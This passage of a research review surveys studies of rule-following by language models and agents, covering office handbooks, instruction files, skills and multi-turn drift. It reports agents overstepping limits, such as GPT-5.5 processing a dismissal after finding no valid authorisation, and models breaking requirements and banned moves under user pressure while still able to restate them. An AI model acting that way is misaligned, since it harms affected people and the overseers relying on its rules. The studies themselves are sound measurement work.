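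Finding the right documents is much of the difficulty, but *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that the best models reached only about 40% even with those documents in the prompt. The remaining failures could come from applying the rules, handling the conversation or using the tools, so they don't directly measure how hard the policy is.

#### Handbooks with rules that refer to each other

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) gave agents office work governed by handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. A procedure in one section might depend on an authority, a template and a deadline from three other sections. Each of the 65 tasks has its own version of a handbook, with different thresholds and people in charge, so a model can't rely on a policy it remembers. Programs check about 13 requirements per task. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 met all of them in 36.2% of its runs, and the best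 model from another company, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 23.5%.

Three of the failures that Panavas and colleagues describe involve conditional rules, and each went wrong at a different point.

- A pharmacy's handbook required laboratory results less than six months old. The result on file was one day too old. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the case to the insurer without opening the result.
- A finance department required a manager's approval for any item over 5,000 dollars. Claude Opus 4.8 found an approval for a 7,500-dollar item and investigated who had posted it. It then mistook the junior analyst who had incurred the expense for the company's controller, and cleared the item.
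- A university's handbook allowed only two named people to authorise a dismissal. GPT-5.5 received an order from someone else, searched for a valid authorisation, found none and processed the dismissal anyway.

Gemini did not check the condition, Claude checked it and got the wrong answer, and GPT-5.5 got the right answer but did not act on it. A clearer trigger might have helped Gemini but would have done little for GPT-5.5, whose failure is the closest of the three to goal neglect.

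The dismissal also shows how one bad decision can break many requirements. After deciding to go ahead, GPT-5.5 filed a ticket, revoked the employee's access, requested final pay, announced the departure and updated the staff list. Across the whole test, failures clustered in the same runs more than chance would predict. GPT-5.5 met every requirement in 21.5% of runs. If its failures had been independent and equally likely for each of 13 requirements, it would have missed at most one in about 57% of runs, but it did so in about 32%. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 had a similar rate of perfect runs and missed at most one requirement in about 46% of runs. Dependent rules would produce this pattern, but so would a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

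#### Prohibitions and required actions

Agents can fail under a policy without doing anything forbidden. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tested agents on customer-records software, with 165 tasks that each included at least one prohibition. The agents kept all the prohibitions in 91.2% of 2,640 runs but met every requirement in only 66.8%. Nearly three quarters of the failed runs broke no prohibition.

An agent can obey many prohibitions by doing nothing, but it can fail at a required action in more ways. Two specifications with ten rules each could therefore differ in difficulty because one mostly forbids actions and the other mostly requires them. None of the four measures in the table above would show this difference.

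### An accidental clash between two rules

Conflicts can be hard to see even for the person who writes the rules. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) wrote a 278-word instruction file and tested how it affected four coding agents. One rule was to implement exactly what each task specified and nothing more. Another was to require a unique key with every request that a program might receive twice, such as a payment that a customer resubmits after a lost connection. The key would let the program recognise the repeat and avoid charging the customer twice.

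The two rules clashed when a task described something that could receive repeated requests but did not mention a key. Dhuri had not planned this. Three agents followed the task and added no key. The fourth, OpenAI's Codex CLI, followed the rule and rejected any request without one. Dhuri's hidden tests never sent a key. Codex passed 99.0% of them without the file and 67.7% with it, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

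Length does not explain the drop, because Codex passed every hidden test when it had a 280-word file without checkable rules. Its score fell in 6 of its 12 projects, and in all six it mentioned the added requirement in its messages. The size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95% interval for the drop of 11 to 53 points. Dhuri ran each combination only once, and mistakes in earlier steps of a project carried over into later ones.

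It is also debatable whether Codex broke a rule. Under another line in the file, agents had to choose the strictest reading of an ambiguous requirement, but without inventing extra work. Dhuri accepts that Codex's reading is defensible, though he based his tests on the task. When two rules conflict, an agent's score depends partly on which one the examiner prefers, since tests based on the key would have failed the other three agents instead.

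Counting the rules would not have predicted this problem, nor would measuring the share of conditional rules or their depth. A list of the actual links between rules would have included it only if someone had already noticed it. Checking the rules two at a time could also miss part of the clash, which involves at least three instructions because the line about ambiguity affects how an agent weighs the other two.

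### Varying structure with the count held fixed

No study has yet shown whether structure predicts broken rules when the number of rules, the difficulty of each rule and the task are all held fixed. ComplexBench compares different instructions of different lengths. AGENTIF compares conditional rules with plain rules that require other things. In CCTU, the task changes with the structure, and the tests of company policies give agents different tasks under different rules. Kutomanov controls these factors more tightly, but does so with rules that don't affect one another.

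In the nearest controlled comparison, from *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026), models judged whether someone else had kept the rules. They received artificial logs of events, such as the appearance of a red oval and a deer, along with between 1 and 20 rules. A simple rule required event *A* to occur and event *B* to occur later. In temporal logic, this is written ◇(*A* ∧ ○◇*B*), where ◇ means "eventually" and ○ means "at the next step". A complex rule combined several such requirements in a tree. The log length stayed the same, and each rule had an even chance of having been kept.

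With simple rules, the strongest models stayed accurate as the number of rules grew, while smaller models got noticeably worse. With complex rules, the strongest models got worse too. How much a longer list reduced accuracy therefore depended on the structure of the rules, which is a reason to study the two together. But the models had to judge every rule they received, so a longer list also meant more work. An agent that misjudges whether a log follows a rule might still follow that rule in its own actions, where it meets the events one at a time.

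Researchers could extend the *AGENTIF* experiment to separate the effect of a rule's structure from that of its difficulty. They would remove the conditions from all the conditional rules, including those the models followed, and add conditions that are always true to the plain rules. The number of rules and what each one requires would stay the same. For dependent rules, they could give the agent the correct result of each earlier step and check whether it then follows the later steps as well as it follows independent rules. Conflicting rules are harder to study this way because no answer can follow both, and the researchers would have to decide in advance which one should take priority.

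## Experiments that vary the instructions and the work separately in language models

In several experiments, people who had learned a rule and been told they would not need it neglected other rules more often than people who had never learned it. No published experiment seems to have tested exactly this in a language model, although doing so would take few resources. An experimenter would write two system prompts with the same rules, add a set of rules whose conditions never hold to one, add harmless text of the same length to the other, and score only the shared rules. The closest studies differ from this design, usually because their extra rules make the prompt longer or apply to the task.

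### Removing rules that do not concern the task

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, searched one programmer's conversations with coding agents for repeated corrections and turned them into 29 rules about matters such as cleanup, workflow and style. They then gave six models 19 new coding tasks with 29 checks in total. A typical task had only one or two checks, so most of the rules probably didn't apply to it.

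Agents passed 31.6% of the checks with no rules, 55.0% with all 29 rules in the prompt, and 54.0% with only the rules that seemed relevant to the task. This suggests that the irrelevant rules did little harm, since removing them didn't help. But a test with so few checks could easily miss an effect of several points, and the selection may have left out some rules that the agents needed.

In a second test, agents first learned rules from simulated users who corrected their work. They then did new tasks with either every learned rule in the prompt or only a relevant selection. Using the selection lowered the violation rate in all six combinations of model and benchmark, by 1.0 to 4.8 percentage points. If the selection made no difference, all six results would point the same way by chance about once in 32 times. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because all six combinations used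 the same three simulated users and the results varied greatly from user to user. For GPT-5.6 Luna on one benchmark, the average violation rate fell from 54.6% to 49.8%, with standard deviations of 18.8 and 16.0 points.

Even if the gain is real, it could come from having fewer rules in the prompt that don't apply, from the agent no longer having to work out which rules do, or from both. Each is an effect of setup complexity, but only the first resembles what happened to people, who knew that the extra rule would never apply.

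Many of the remaining failures looked like goal neglect. Zhou and colleagues describe agents that acknowledged a correction or repeated the rule in their plan but then did not follow it. When software also checked the agents' work against the relevant rules, compliance rose to 70.1%, a much larger gain than any from shortening the list.

### Skills that the agent has no use for

Many agents have a library of *skills*, or sets of instructions for particular jobs such as editing a PDF. The prompt contains a short description of each skill, and the agent loads the full instructions when it judges that a task calls for them. Each description works like a conditional rule, and a skill that doesn't apply to the current task is like the refund agent's rules about mattresses.

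*Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) kept the tasks and the useful skills the same and added up to 1,000 irrelevant skills. Agents loaded no skill in 9.2% of runs without irrelevant skills, 13.0% with 10, 27.9% with 100 and 50.8% with 1,000. When they missed the useful skills, they usually continued the task without loading any and seldom loaded a wrong one, much as people who neglect the plus or minus sign keep reading from the same side.

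*Skill-Use* (2026) found the same kind of failure with libraries of 1, 10, 20 and 30 skills. Most of the harm came between 1 and 10 skills, with little change afterwards. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, the first ten irrelevant skills had little effect, and the decline continued up to a thousand. The two studies therefore disagree on how large a library has to be before it does harm.

An agent that never loads a skill can't follow the rules in it. But neither study tested whether extra skills make agents break rules already in the prompt, which would be closer to interference between rules.

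*EconSkills* (2026) tested web agents with the full text of skills in the prompt. The agents completed 28.1% of 360 tasks without skills, 24.4% with five random skills and 11.4% with all 50. The drop with five skills could be chance (p = .085), but the drop with 50 could not. The study measured task completion, so the agents may have followed an unsuitable procedure from one of the skills rather than neglected a rule.

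In one case, irrelevant skill descriptions alone seem to have changed an agent's answer. *The Regression Tax* (2026) describes a task that required a moving average of a customs-duty rate. The agent correctly answered 37.708% without skills, but answered 38.757% with each of three skill libraries, although it never opened any of the skills. This task was picked as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such effects are.

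A longer library also has more text, which could explain much of the harm. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) reports that a new rule has less effect when the skill's text already fills more of the space the model can use. But extra text can also help. When a rule appeared twice, deleting one copy lowered compliance with it by an average of 12 points across 27 cases, whereas a complexity measure based on line count would predict an improvement.

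### The same eight rules in different texts

Kutomanov varied the rules and the work independently in the word-replacement task described earlier. The text consists of one-syllable nouns in random order, and a typical rule is "lake -> stone". The model must leave words without a rule unchanged.

A program compares the answer with the correct version line by line, with ten words to a line. If the model skips a word, the program may fail to match the rest of that line, but it starts again at the next one. If the answer loses all of the text's structure, the program counts every replacement it can't match as a failure. Some failures therefore occur because the model lost its place in the text, even if it would have applied the rule correctly.

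Kutomanov tested GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024, on 2,958 tasks with 1 to 256 rules and texts of 20 to 10,240 words. The tasks required 642,430 word replacements, an average of 217 per task. Replacements in the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent replacements would. The analysis allows for this.

One comparison held the number of rules at eight. When the text had eight different words, all of which had to be replaced, the model got about half the replacements right. When the text had 64 different words, it got nearly all the replacements right, even though the text was longer. The number of rules therefore can't explain the difference.

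Kutomanov calls the share of different words that have a rule the *replacement density*. It is *m*/*D* for *m* rules and *D* different words, so it was 1 in the harder text and 1/8 in the easier one. To separate density from the other demands on the model, he fitted the equation

ln(*π* / (1 − *π*)) = *VS*(*v*, *s*) + *P*(*m*/*D*) + *M*(*m*) + *R*(*r*) + *b*

where *π* is the probability of a correct replacement. The terms on the right stand for the combined effect of the text's length *v* and the word's position *s*, the effect of density, the effect of the number of rules, and the effect of the rule's place *r* in the list. The last term, *b*, allows some tasks to be harder than others for no reason that the equation covers.

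He then calculated the *instruction capacity*, the number of rules at which the share of correct replacements falls to 95% when all the other loads are as low as possible. It was about 37 to 38 rules for GPT-4o mini. At full density, it fell to 18 or 19, so both the number of rules and the density affected how well the model followed them.

These capacities are calculated from the equation, so they depend on how well it can separate one load from another. Very low densities are possible only in long texts, and the estimated effects of length and density were strongly correlated (.76). Unchanged words may also help the model keep track of its place in the text, in which case a dense text would be hard for a reason that has little to do with how many rules it requires.

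#### Why extra rules can do more harm in hard cases

The equation adds up effects on the logarithm of the odds, so a complex setup can lower accuracy more when the work is hard. Suppose some extra rules lower the log odds by 1. If the work is easy and the model gets 99% of replacements right, its score falls to 97%. If the work is hard and it gets 80% right, its score falls to 60%. A developer would see almost no harm from the extra rules in easy cases and a lot in hard ones, even though the equation just adds the effect of the rules to the effect of the work's difficulty.

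Kutomanov also tried a statistical model in which each load could change the effects of the others. It fit the original data better but did not improve predictions for new combinations of loads by as much. His results can therefore be explained without a special interaction between rules and work, but they still imply that a test with easy cases would underestimate how much extra rules hurt performance.

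Accuracy also depended on how far the model was into its answer. It was roughly level at first, but past a certain point each doubling of the distance from the start divided the odds of a correct replacement by about 14. For texts of up to about 320 words, length made no clear difference to accuracy at the start of the answer.

Kutomanov could measure the effect of idle rules by adding rules for words that do not occur in the text, which would lengthen the list without changing the correct answer. He would also need to test other models, since when Arize repeated the keyword test, it found that limits measured in 2025 no longer held for models released a year later.

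### A comment at the start of every function

In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, Damon McMillan tested the coding agent Claude Code over 1,650 sessions, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6. One rule in the instruction file told the agent to begin every new or changed function with the comment "// @tracked", supposedly for a code audit. A program then checked each function for the comment. Agents without an instruction file never wrote it, so agents that did were responding to the rule.

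McMillan varied four features of the instructions and ran 50 sessions for each version. The rest of the file was modeled on the topics in real instruction files.

| What changed | Versions | Functions with the comment (%) | p | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60.0, 65.2, 67.7, 64.0 | .16 | 0.096 |
| Position of the rule | Five places from top to bottom | 67.7, 63.2, 64.0, 64.0, 61.8 | .83 | none given |
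| Number of files | One, two, four | 67.7, 68.2, 61.7 | .19 | none given |
| Contradicting instruction | Absent, present | 63.7, 64.1 | .76 | 0.053 |

Agents with the shortest file followed the rule least often, the opposite of what interference would produce. A Bayes factor of 0.096 means the data favour no effect of length by about ten to one over the range of effects McMillan allowed for in advance. This evidence is weaker with the narrowest range McMillan tried, which gave a factor of 0.197, or about five to one. For the contradicting instruction, the data favour no effect by about nineteen to one, and by between four and five to one with the narrowest range.

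The experiment had at least a 98% chance of detecting a 15-point effect of file length, but only a 70% chance of detecting a 10-point effect. It could easily have missed a five-point loss, which a developer might accept on an audit comment but not on a rule about payments.

The results for position and number of files are less conclusive. The largest differences were about 6 points, in favour of the top of the file over the bottom and of one file over four. The margin of error on these differences was 5.9 points, so effects of nearly 12 points are possible. McMillan argues that the results rule out effects above about 6 points, but this counts only the margin of error and leaves out the differences it should be added to.

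The contradicting instruction was to put comments only above functions, never inside them. It did not mention the audit comment, so agents may have treated that comment as an exception. A more direct contradiction might have had more effect.

#### Whether so simple a rule can reveal interference

Agents might follow a trivial rule in conditions where they would neglect a harder one. McMillan warns that the results may not apply to rules such as always running the tests before reporting that the work is finished. But the ease of the rule can't fully explain why longer files didn't detectably reduce compliance. Agents followed the rule only 60 to 68% of the time across the different file lengths, so compliance had plenty of room to fall. The rules that people neglect in psychology experiments are also simple.

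A more serious limitation is that the comment rule had little to do with the rest of the file. Bhandari and Duncan found that, in people, rules interfere mainly with others in the same sub-task. If the same is true of language models, lines about build commands or project structure should interfere little with a rule about comments. McMillan varied the number of lines, and some of those lines may not have been rules. Adding twenty other rules about how to write a function would test interference better, although these would also give the model more work to do.

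The comment rule also applies every time the agent writes a function. People usually neglect a rule when the signal for it is infrequent or unclear, like Biondo's arbitrary symbols between the photographs. An agent might follow a rule that it uses all the time and still forget one that applies only to functions that delete customer data. McMillan could have tested this by keeping the file the same and telling the agent to add the comment only to a rare kind of function.

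### Differences between tasks and within a session

The sessions used five coding tasks, and each task appeared equally often with each version of the file. Compliance differed much more between tasks than between versions.

| Task | Functions per session | Functions with the comment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Add a page that reports whether the server works | 1.0 | 82.6 |
| Build a reusable button | 1.2 | 84.4 |
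| Add a login system | 16.0 | 72.7 |
| Build an analytics dashboard | 15.0 | 71.3 |
| Reorganise an existing sidebar | 17.5 | 45.1 |

The dashboard and sidebar tasks involved a similar number of functions, yet compliance differed by 26.2 points, so the work can matter a great deal. The sidebar was the only task that mainly required changes to existing code. None of that code had the comment, so agents may have been copying the style around them. McMillan does not claim that modifying code generally makes agents less compliant. The tasks also differ in other ways, so we can't tell which part of the work is responsible for the gap.

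With Claude Code, an instruction file twenty times as long had no detectable effect, while the task made a large difference. This is almost the reverse of the pattern in people, where an unused rule often increased neglect and harder work usually did not. The comparison is loose, because the psychologists added a specific competing rule and changed the difficulty of a single task, whereas McMillan added general text and compared entirely different tasks.

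McMillan tested every version of the file ten times with every task, so the sessions varied the setup and the work separately. However, the planned analysis treated differences between tasks as noise and did not test whether a long file did more harm on harder tasks. With ten sessions per combination, such a test would detect only a large effect.

Compliance also fell within sessions. Each additional function the agent wrote lowered the odds of compliance by an average of 5.6% (odds ratio 0.944). An agent that started at 80% compliance would be at about 69% after ten more functions. McMillan noticed the pattern while analysing the data and recommends testing it again. Compliance also trended downward in a second, larger codebase and with another model, Claude Opus 4.6.

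The average combines very different patterns across tasks. Compliance did not decline steadily in the login task, but the odds of compliance fell by 4.5% per function in the sidebar task and 17% in the dashboard task. In the dashboard task, compliance in files that define parts of a page fell from 98% in the first three positions to 66% in the middle of the session and 14% towards the end. Compliance in files for whole pages and layouts stayed high throughout. Because agents chose the order of the functions, later ones could also have been harder or less suited to the comment than earlier ones.

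Among sessions with at least one omission, the median first omission came at the fourth function, which seems early if the agents were gradually losing the rule. After the first omission, agents still added the comment to 55% of functions. By contrast, Bhandari and Duncan's participants who failed mostly settled into making the same error every time, so the agents behaved more like people who have lapses of attention.

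In 112 of the 1,150 main sessions that had an instruction file, the agent explicitly mentioned the rule, but it still left the comment out of 28% of the functions in those 112 sessions. This resembles goal neglect. McMillan didn't ask agents to state the rule, so we don't know how often they could have done so in the other sessions.

### One formatting rule and a growing amount of work

In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) started with 90 prompts that each asked for a piece of writing with a formatting rule, such as using only capital letters or ending with an exact phrase. Mittal then kept the rule in each prompt the same and added a second task, such as a trivia question, arithmetic problems or an article to summarise. A program checked whether each answer followed the formatting rule.

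Another version left out the original writing task, put the formatting rule under a prominent heading, and ended with a reminder to follow it. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the rule for each version.

| Added work | o4-mini | DeepSeek V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B | o4-mini, reminder | DeepSeek V3.1, reminder | Llama 3.3 70B, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1 | 89.3 | 88.9 | – | – | – |
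| Trivia question | 82.2 | 83.0 | 87.8 | 93.3 | 92.2 | 92.2 |
| One arithmetic problem | 83.6 | 78.5 | 81.9 | 94.8 | 91.5 | 90.0 |
| Three arithmetic problems | 71.1 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 95.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Five arithmetic problems | 66.7 | 72.2 | 70.4 | 92.6 | 100 | 98.1 |
| Article summary | 77.5 | 78.9 | 86.8 | 98.4 | 100 | 100 |

In the version without the reminder, extra work lowered compliance in every case. Mittal reports drops of 2 to 21%, while the differences in the table range from 1.1 to 19.5 percentage points. DeepSeek and Llama did better with three arithmetic problems than with one, so compliance did not fall steadily as the work increased. The results for five problems are uncertain, with a 95% interval of 54% to 80% for o4-mini.

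Compliance fell most for rules about the end of an answer. Adding one arithmetic problem lowered DeepSeek's compliance by 50 points for rules that required a particular ending, but did not lower it for bans on certain words. Mittal compares this to failures of prospective memory in people. On this account, a model has to apply a ban throughout its answer, but an instruction about the ending has lost much of its influence by the time the model reaches the end of a long answer.

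Some of the apparent forgetting could instead come from ambiguity about which part of the answer the rule covered. The prompts contained a request for a piece of writing with a certain ending, followed by "Additionally, please also complete the following". A model could reasonably end the piece with the required phrase and then solve the arithmetic problem. The program would count this as a failure because the phrase no longer came at the end of the whole answer. Similarly, a model might put only the first task in a required data format.

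When the prompt included the reminder, the rule covered only one job. Compliance stayed at 90% or above and did not consistently fall as the number of arithmetic problems rose from one to five, which is closer to the results in people. Mittal changed several parts of the prompt at once, so the improvement may have come from the reminder, the heading or the removal of the writing job. But the results suggest that more arithmetic alone was not enough to make these models stop following a single clear rule.

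The formatting rule may also have interfered with the arithmetic. Without a rule, o4-mini solved 93% of single problems, but with a rule and three problems its accuracy was 27%. These two conditions differ in the number of problems as well as the rule. Accuracy then rose to 54% with five problems, which is hard to explain if the combined burden of the rule and the arithmetic caused the drop.

### Adding rules and arithmetic together

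A smaller experiment by Mittal crossed one to five formatting rules with zero to three arithmetic problems. These are the percentages of answers that followed every rule at the lowest and highest numbers of rules and problems, averaged over prompts with and without a reminder.

| Model | One rule, no arithmetic | Five rules, no arithmetic | One rule, three problems | Five rules, three problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
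| o4-mini | 100 | 55.0 | 97.1 | 32.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100 | 65.0 | 85.0 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 95.0 | 100 | 75.0 |

Adding three problems lowered o4-mini's compliance by 3 points when it had one rule to follow and by over 22 points when it had five. Llama showed a similar pattern, with no loss for one rule and a 20-point loss for five. DeepSeek showed the opposite, losing 15 points with one rule and none with five.

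Counting an answer as compliant only if it follows every rule exaggerates the difference between one rule and five. If Llama's five rules were equally hard and its failures independent, a fall from 95% to 75% would correspond to a fall in per-rule compliance from about 99% to 94%. The extra rules all applied to the answer, so moving from one to five made both the setup and the work harder. Each combination was tested on only ten prompts in a single run, so one answer could change a result by as much as five points.

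Apparent effects of this kind can disappear when measurements are repeated. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) measured how many identical items a model could count correctly while it also had another task to do. In single measurements, applying a rule to a row of numbers seemed to reduce this limit by 36% in one model and 28% in another. When they measured each model five times, the limit was 8% higher with the extra task in one model and 8% lower in the other. Neither result was worse than with harmless text of similar length.

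One of the other tasks, following a chain of references, clearly reduced Claude Sonnet 5's counting limit, by a third in all five measurements. Gemini 3.7 Flash's limit fell by about a fifth when it had to apply a rule to a whole grid, but Dai and Fan could not distinguish this from the effect of a longer prompt. These results don't measure how extra work affects compliance, because counting is not the same as following rules. But they show why Mittal's crossed experiment needs repeated runs and prompts of matched length before the contrast between DeepSeek and the other two models can be treated as real.

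## Rule-following over long conversations and agent runs

*Drift* is a decline in compliance over a conversation or an agent run. McMillan saw compliance fall as coding agents wrote more functions in a session. The refund agent with fifteen rules might do as well as the agent with five on the customer's first message but worse on her thirtieth. If agents with longer specifications drift faster, a developer could predict late failures before the run begins. If drift comes instead from the length of the conversation or from what the customer keeps asking for, the developer would have to monitor the run.

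### Rules that arrive one at a time

Two tests from 2024 add rules as the conversation goes on, so the number of rules and the number of turns rise together. One of them, Multi-IF, adds one rule at the second turn and another at the third, and the earlier rules still apply. In Kutomanov's summary of the results, compliance by OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 87.7% to 70.7% over the three turns.

In MMMT-IF, models answer questions about images for up to 20 turns and receive up to six formatting rules along the way. Per-rule compliance, averaged over three models, fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the twentieth. Compliance also fell as rules were added. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's dropped from 100% with one rule in force to 74% with six, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's dropped from 68% to 40%. Answers with six rules in force tend to come later in the conversation, so either the number of rules or the number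 of turns could explain these drops.

### One rule or three over fifty turns

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *SEQUOR* by giving some conversations a fixed number of rules at the start. They took 1,446 rules from real conversations with chatbots, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and simulated 200 users who each asked 50 questions about their day. A judge model checked every answer from eleven models and counted it as correct only if it followed all the rules in force at that turn.

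The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell between the first turn and the fiftieth.

| Model | One rule | Three rules from the start | Three rules, added ten turns apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 10.5 | 24.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 16.0 | 33.0 | 50.0 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 4.5 | 16.5 | 40.5 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 34.5 | 23.5 | 67.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.5 | 62.0 | 93.5 |
| Average of eleven models | 26.1 | 37.5 | 65.4 |

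The paper's abstract mentions drops of more than 11% with one rule, well below the average of 26 points. With three rules from the start, accuracy was lower at the first turn and then usually fell further. This is the clearest sign that the effects of the initial number of rules and the elapsed time combine. A developer could use the number of rules to help predict whether a late answer will follow all of them.

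Gemini's larger drop with three rules doesn't show that the rules interfered with one another, because a model with three rules has three chances to fail. If Gemini kept a single rule in 95% of its first answers, a 10.5-point loss would leave it at 84.5% in its last ones. If it kept each of three rules at those rates, independently of the others, its share of perfect answers would fall from 86% to 60%. That drop of about 25 points is close to the actual drop of 24. The judge checked each rule separately, so comparing per-rule scores would show whether Gemini's compliance with a rule falls faster when it must also follow two others.

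The drop in the last column is larger partly because those conversations began with only one rule. But from turn 21, when all three rules were in force, accuracy was lower than in any other kind of conversation, including those with three rules from the start. Models therefore did better when they received all the rules together. Duncan's group found the opposite in 2008 with people, who neglected more instructions when they heard them all at the start. But each set of instructions in that experiment applied only to its own block, while in SEQUOR each new rule applied in addition to the earlier ones.

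In other conversations, a new rule replaced the old one every five or ten turns. Accuracy returned to about its first-turn level after each replacement, even at turn 41, so a long history did not stop the models from following a rule they had just received. But accuracy often then fell faster than it had at the start, which suggests that the earlier conversation still had some effect.

Some of the drift occurred because the rule was no longer in the text the model received. When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, the software kept only the most recent part and dropped any rule given in the first turn. This probably affected GPT-oss 120B, whose conversations with one rule averaged 95,000 tokens and varied widely in length. It can't explain the result for Gemma 3 4B, which lost the most accuracy even though its conversations averaged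 only 27,000 tokens.

#### Smaller changes with a single rule

Rule-following can also decline only slightly over a conversation. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven models one rule per conversation and counted an answer only if it kept the rule and did what the user asked. The models averaged 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. In a longer test with six of the models, compliance with rules about numbers, format and logic was 94.4% at turn 12 and 90.3% at turn 50, a difference of three answers out of 72. Five of the failures at turn 50 involved numerical rules, and in all five the model had to count something in its own answer. Those failures may be due more to the difficulty of counting than to the length of the conversation.

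Agents in use also drift. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examined an agent from a randomised trial that was designed to help people reflect. The agent kept to its length limit in 82% of replies early in a session but only 62% after the fifteenth turn. The second figure comes only from longer sessions, in which people may send messages that call for longer replies.

### Research proposals under pressure

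Counting turns doesn't separate the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of what the user asks for during it. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, varied the user's requests while keeping the number of turns the same. The test, DriftBench, has 38 research briefs from 24 fields. Each brief sets an objective, five to eight firm requirements and three to five banned moves. One brief, about measles outbreaks in American counties, requires at least 20 counties with confirmed cases, excludes counties with fewer than 10,000 residents, and bans simulations of how the disease spreads.

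Seven models wrote proposals under four conditions, for a total of 2,116 usable runs:

- In the single-answer condition, the model writes its final proposal immediately.
- In the neutral condition, the model proposes an idea, the user writes "Continue." four times, and the model then writes the final proposal.
- In the pressure condition, the four messages in the middle ask the model to make the idea more novel and publishable, strengthen the design, add one more component and tighten the causal story.
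- In the checkpoint condition, the user applies the same pressure, but the model also has to go back over the brief after the second and fourth turns.

The system prompt was the same throughout. It told the model to track the requirements and to refuse any refinement that would break one.

Kruthof used a *restatement probe* to find out whether the models still had access to the rules. After each of the first five turns, the software copied the conversation and asked the model, in the copy, to reproduce the objective, requirements and banned moves word for word. The reply never entered the original conversation, so it couldn't act as a reminder. Models reproduced the brief almost perfectly. The main exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose accuracy rose from 81% to 100% when Kruthof repeated the probes with a higher limit on reply length.

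A judge model then scored each final proposal from 0 to 4, where 4 means that it fully meets every requirement. The *knows-but-violates rate* is the share of pressure runs in which the model reproduced at least 80% of the rules when last probed, but its proposal scored below 4. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the rate ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, it ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%. Both judges ranked GPT-5.4 best but differed on which model was worst. They gave similar estimates of how much pressure lowered the scores, so the effect of pressure is more reliable than the rates themselves.

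#### What the pressure added

Many of these failures would have occurred without any pressure, so the measure's name can mislead. Across the seven models combined, 33% of single answers scored below 4, compared with 31% of proposals in the neutral condition and 53% under pressure. On average, five additional turns did not detectably increase that share, but the content of the user's requests raised it by about 20 percentage points.

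The next table gives the share of runs in which each model could reproduce the rules but did not fully follow them. GPT-5.4 judged Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Opus judged the other models.

| Model | "Continue." only | Pressure | Pressure with checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.9 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.6 | 15.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 24.0 | 55.4 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 27.6 | 76.3 | 72.4 |
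| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.6 | 93.4 | 92.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.7 | 98.7 | 86.8 |

Sonnet's rate was already near the maximum without pressure, so we can learn little about drift from its 98.7% under pressure. Opus judged the same runs more leniently and put Sonnet's rate at 75.0%.

Kruthof also scored two models after every turn. Under pressure, the share of Flash-Lite's proposals that fell short rose from 42% at the first turn to 79% at the second, which was the first to ask for more novelty, and reached 87% by the fifth. GPT-5.4's share never exceeded 21%. If conversation length had caused Flash-Lite's failures, they should have increased more gradually and also appeared in the neutral condition. No DriftBench conversation filled more than 6.3% of a model's context window.

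*Persistent Personas?* (2025), which asked models to play a character, found that the type of conversation also mattered. The models lost the character faster when the conversation had another goal than when it was about the character, even though no conversation came close to filling the context window.

#### The number of requirements

Kruthof found that briefs with more requirements did not have significantly higher knows-but-violates rates. Each additional requirement multiplied the odds of failure by an estimated 1.10, with a 95% interval of 0.73 to 1.65. But the briefs had only five to eight requirements, and across that range the interval is consistent with anything from a 60% reduction in the odds to odds about 4.5 times as high.

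The result doesn't rule out that proposals with more requirements fail more often simply because there are more requirements to break. If half the proposals with five requirements failed, and each requirement carried the same independent risk of being broken, about two thirds of the proposals with eight would fail. That corresponds to multiplying the odds of failure by about 1.27 for each added requirement, which is well within the interval. DriftBench therefore provides good evidence that pressure affects rule-following but almost none on whether setup complexity does.

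A specification's clarity can matter separately from its length. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to invest a budget, and one version of the system prompt stated that the budget included the stocks they already held. GPT-5 mini drifted from its goal without this statement but not with it. The statement made little difference to most other models' behavior.

### Where the likeness to goal neglect stops

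A model that can reproduce a rule but doesn't follow it resembles a person with goal neglect. The errors also began early in both cases. Most of Flash-Lite's failures appeared by the second turn, and Bhandari and Duncan's participants settled into their errors within about ten trials.

However, the brief was still in the model's context when it answered the probe. The probe tests whether a model can find and copy the rules, while psychologists ask people to recall them. (Biondo's participants, though, neglected symbols that were on a card in front of them.)

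The user also asked the model for things that conflicted with the brief. A model told to "add one more component" may find it hard to stay within a budget, whereas someone who misses a plus sign has no competing request. Resource limits had the highest failure rate, at 25.7% of the checks under pressure, compared with 3.6% for prohibitions. All seven models made their proposals more complicated under pressure, which also raised the running load. A proposal that stretches a requirement could be a compromise between two instructions rather than a failure to act on one of them.

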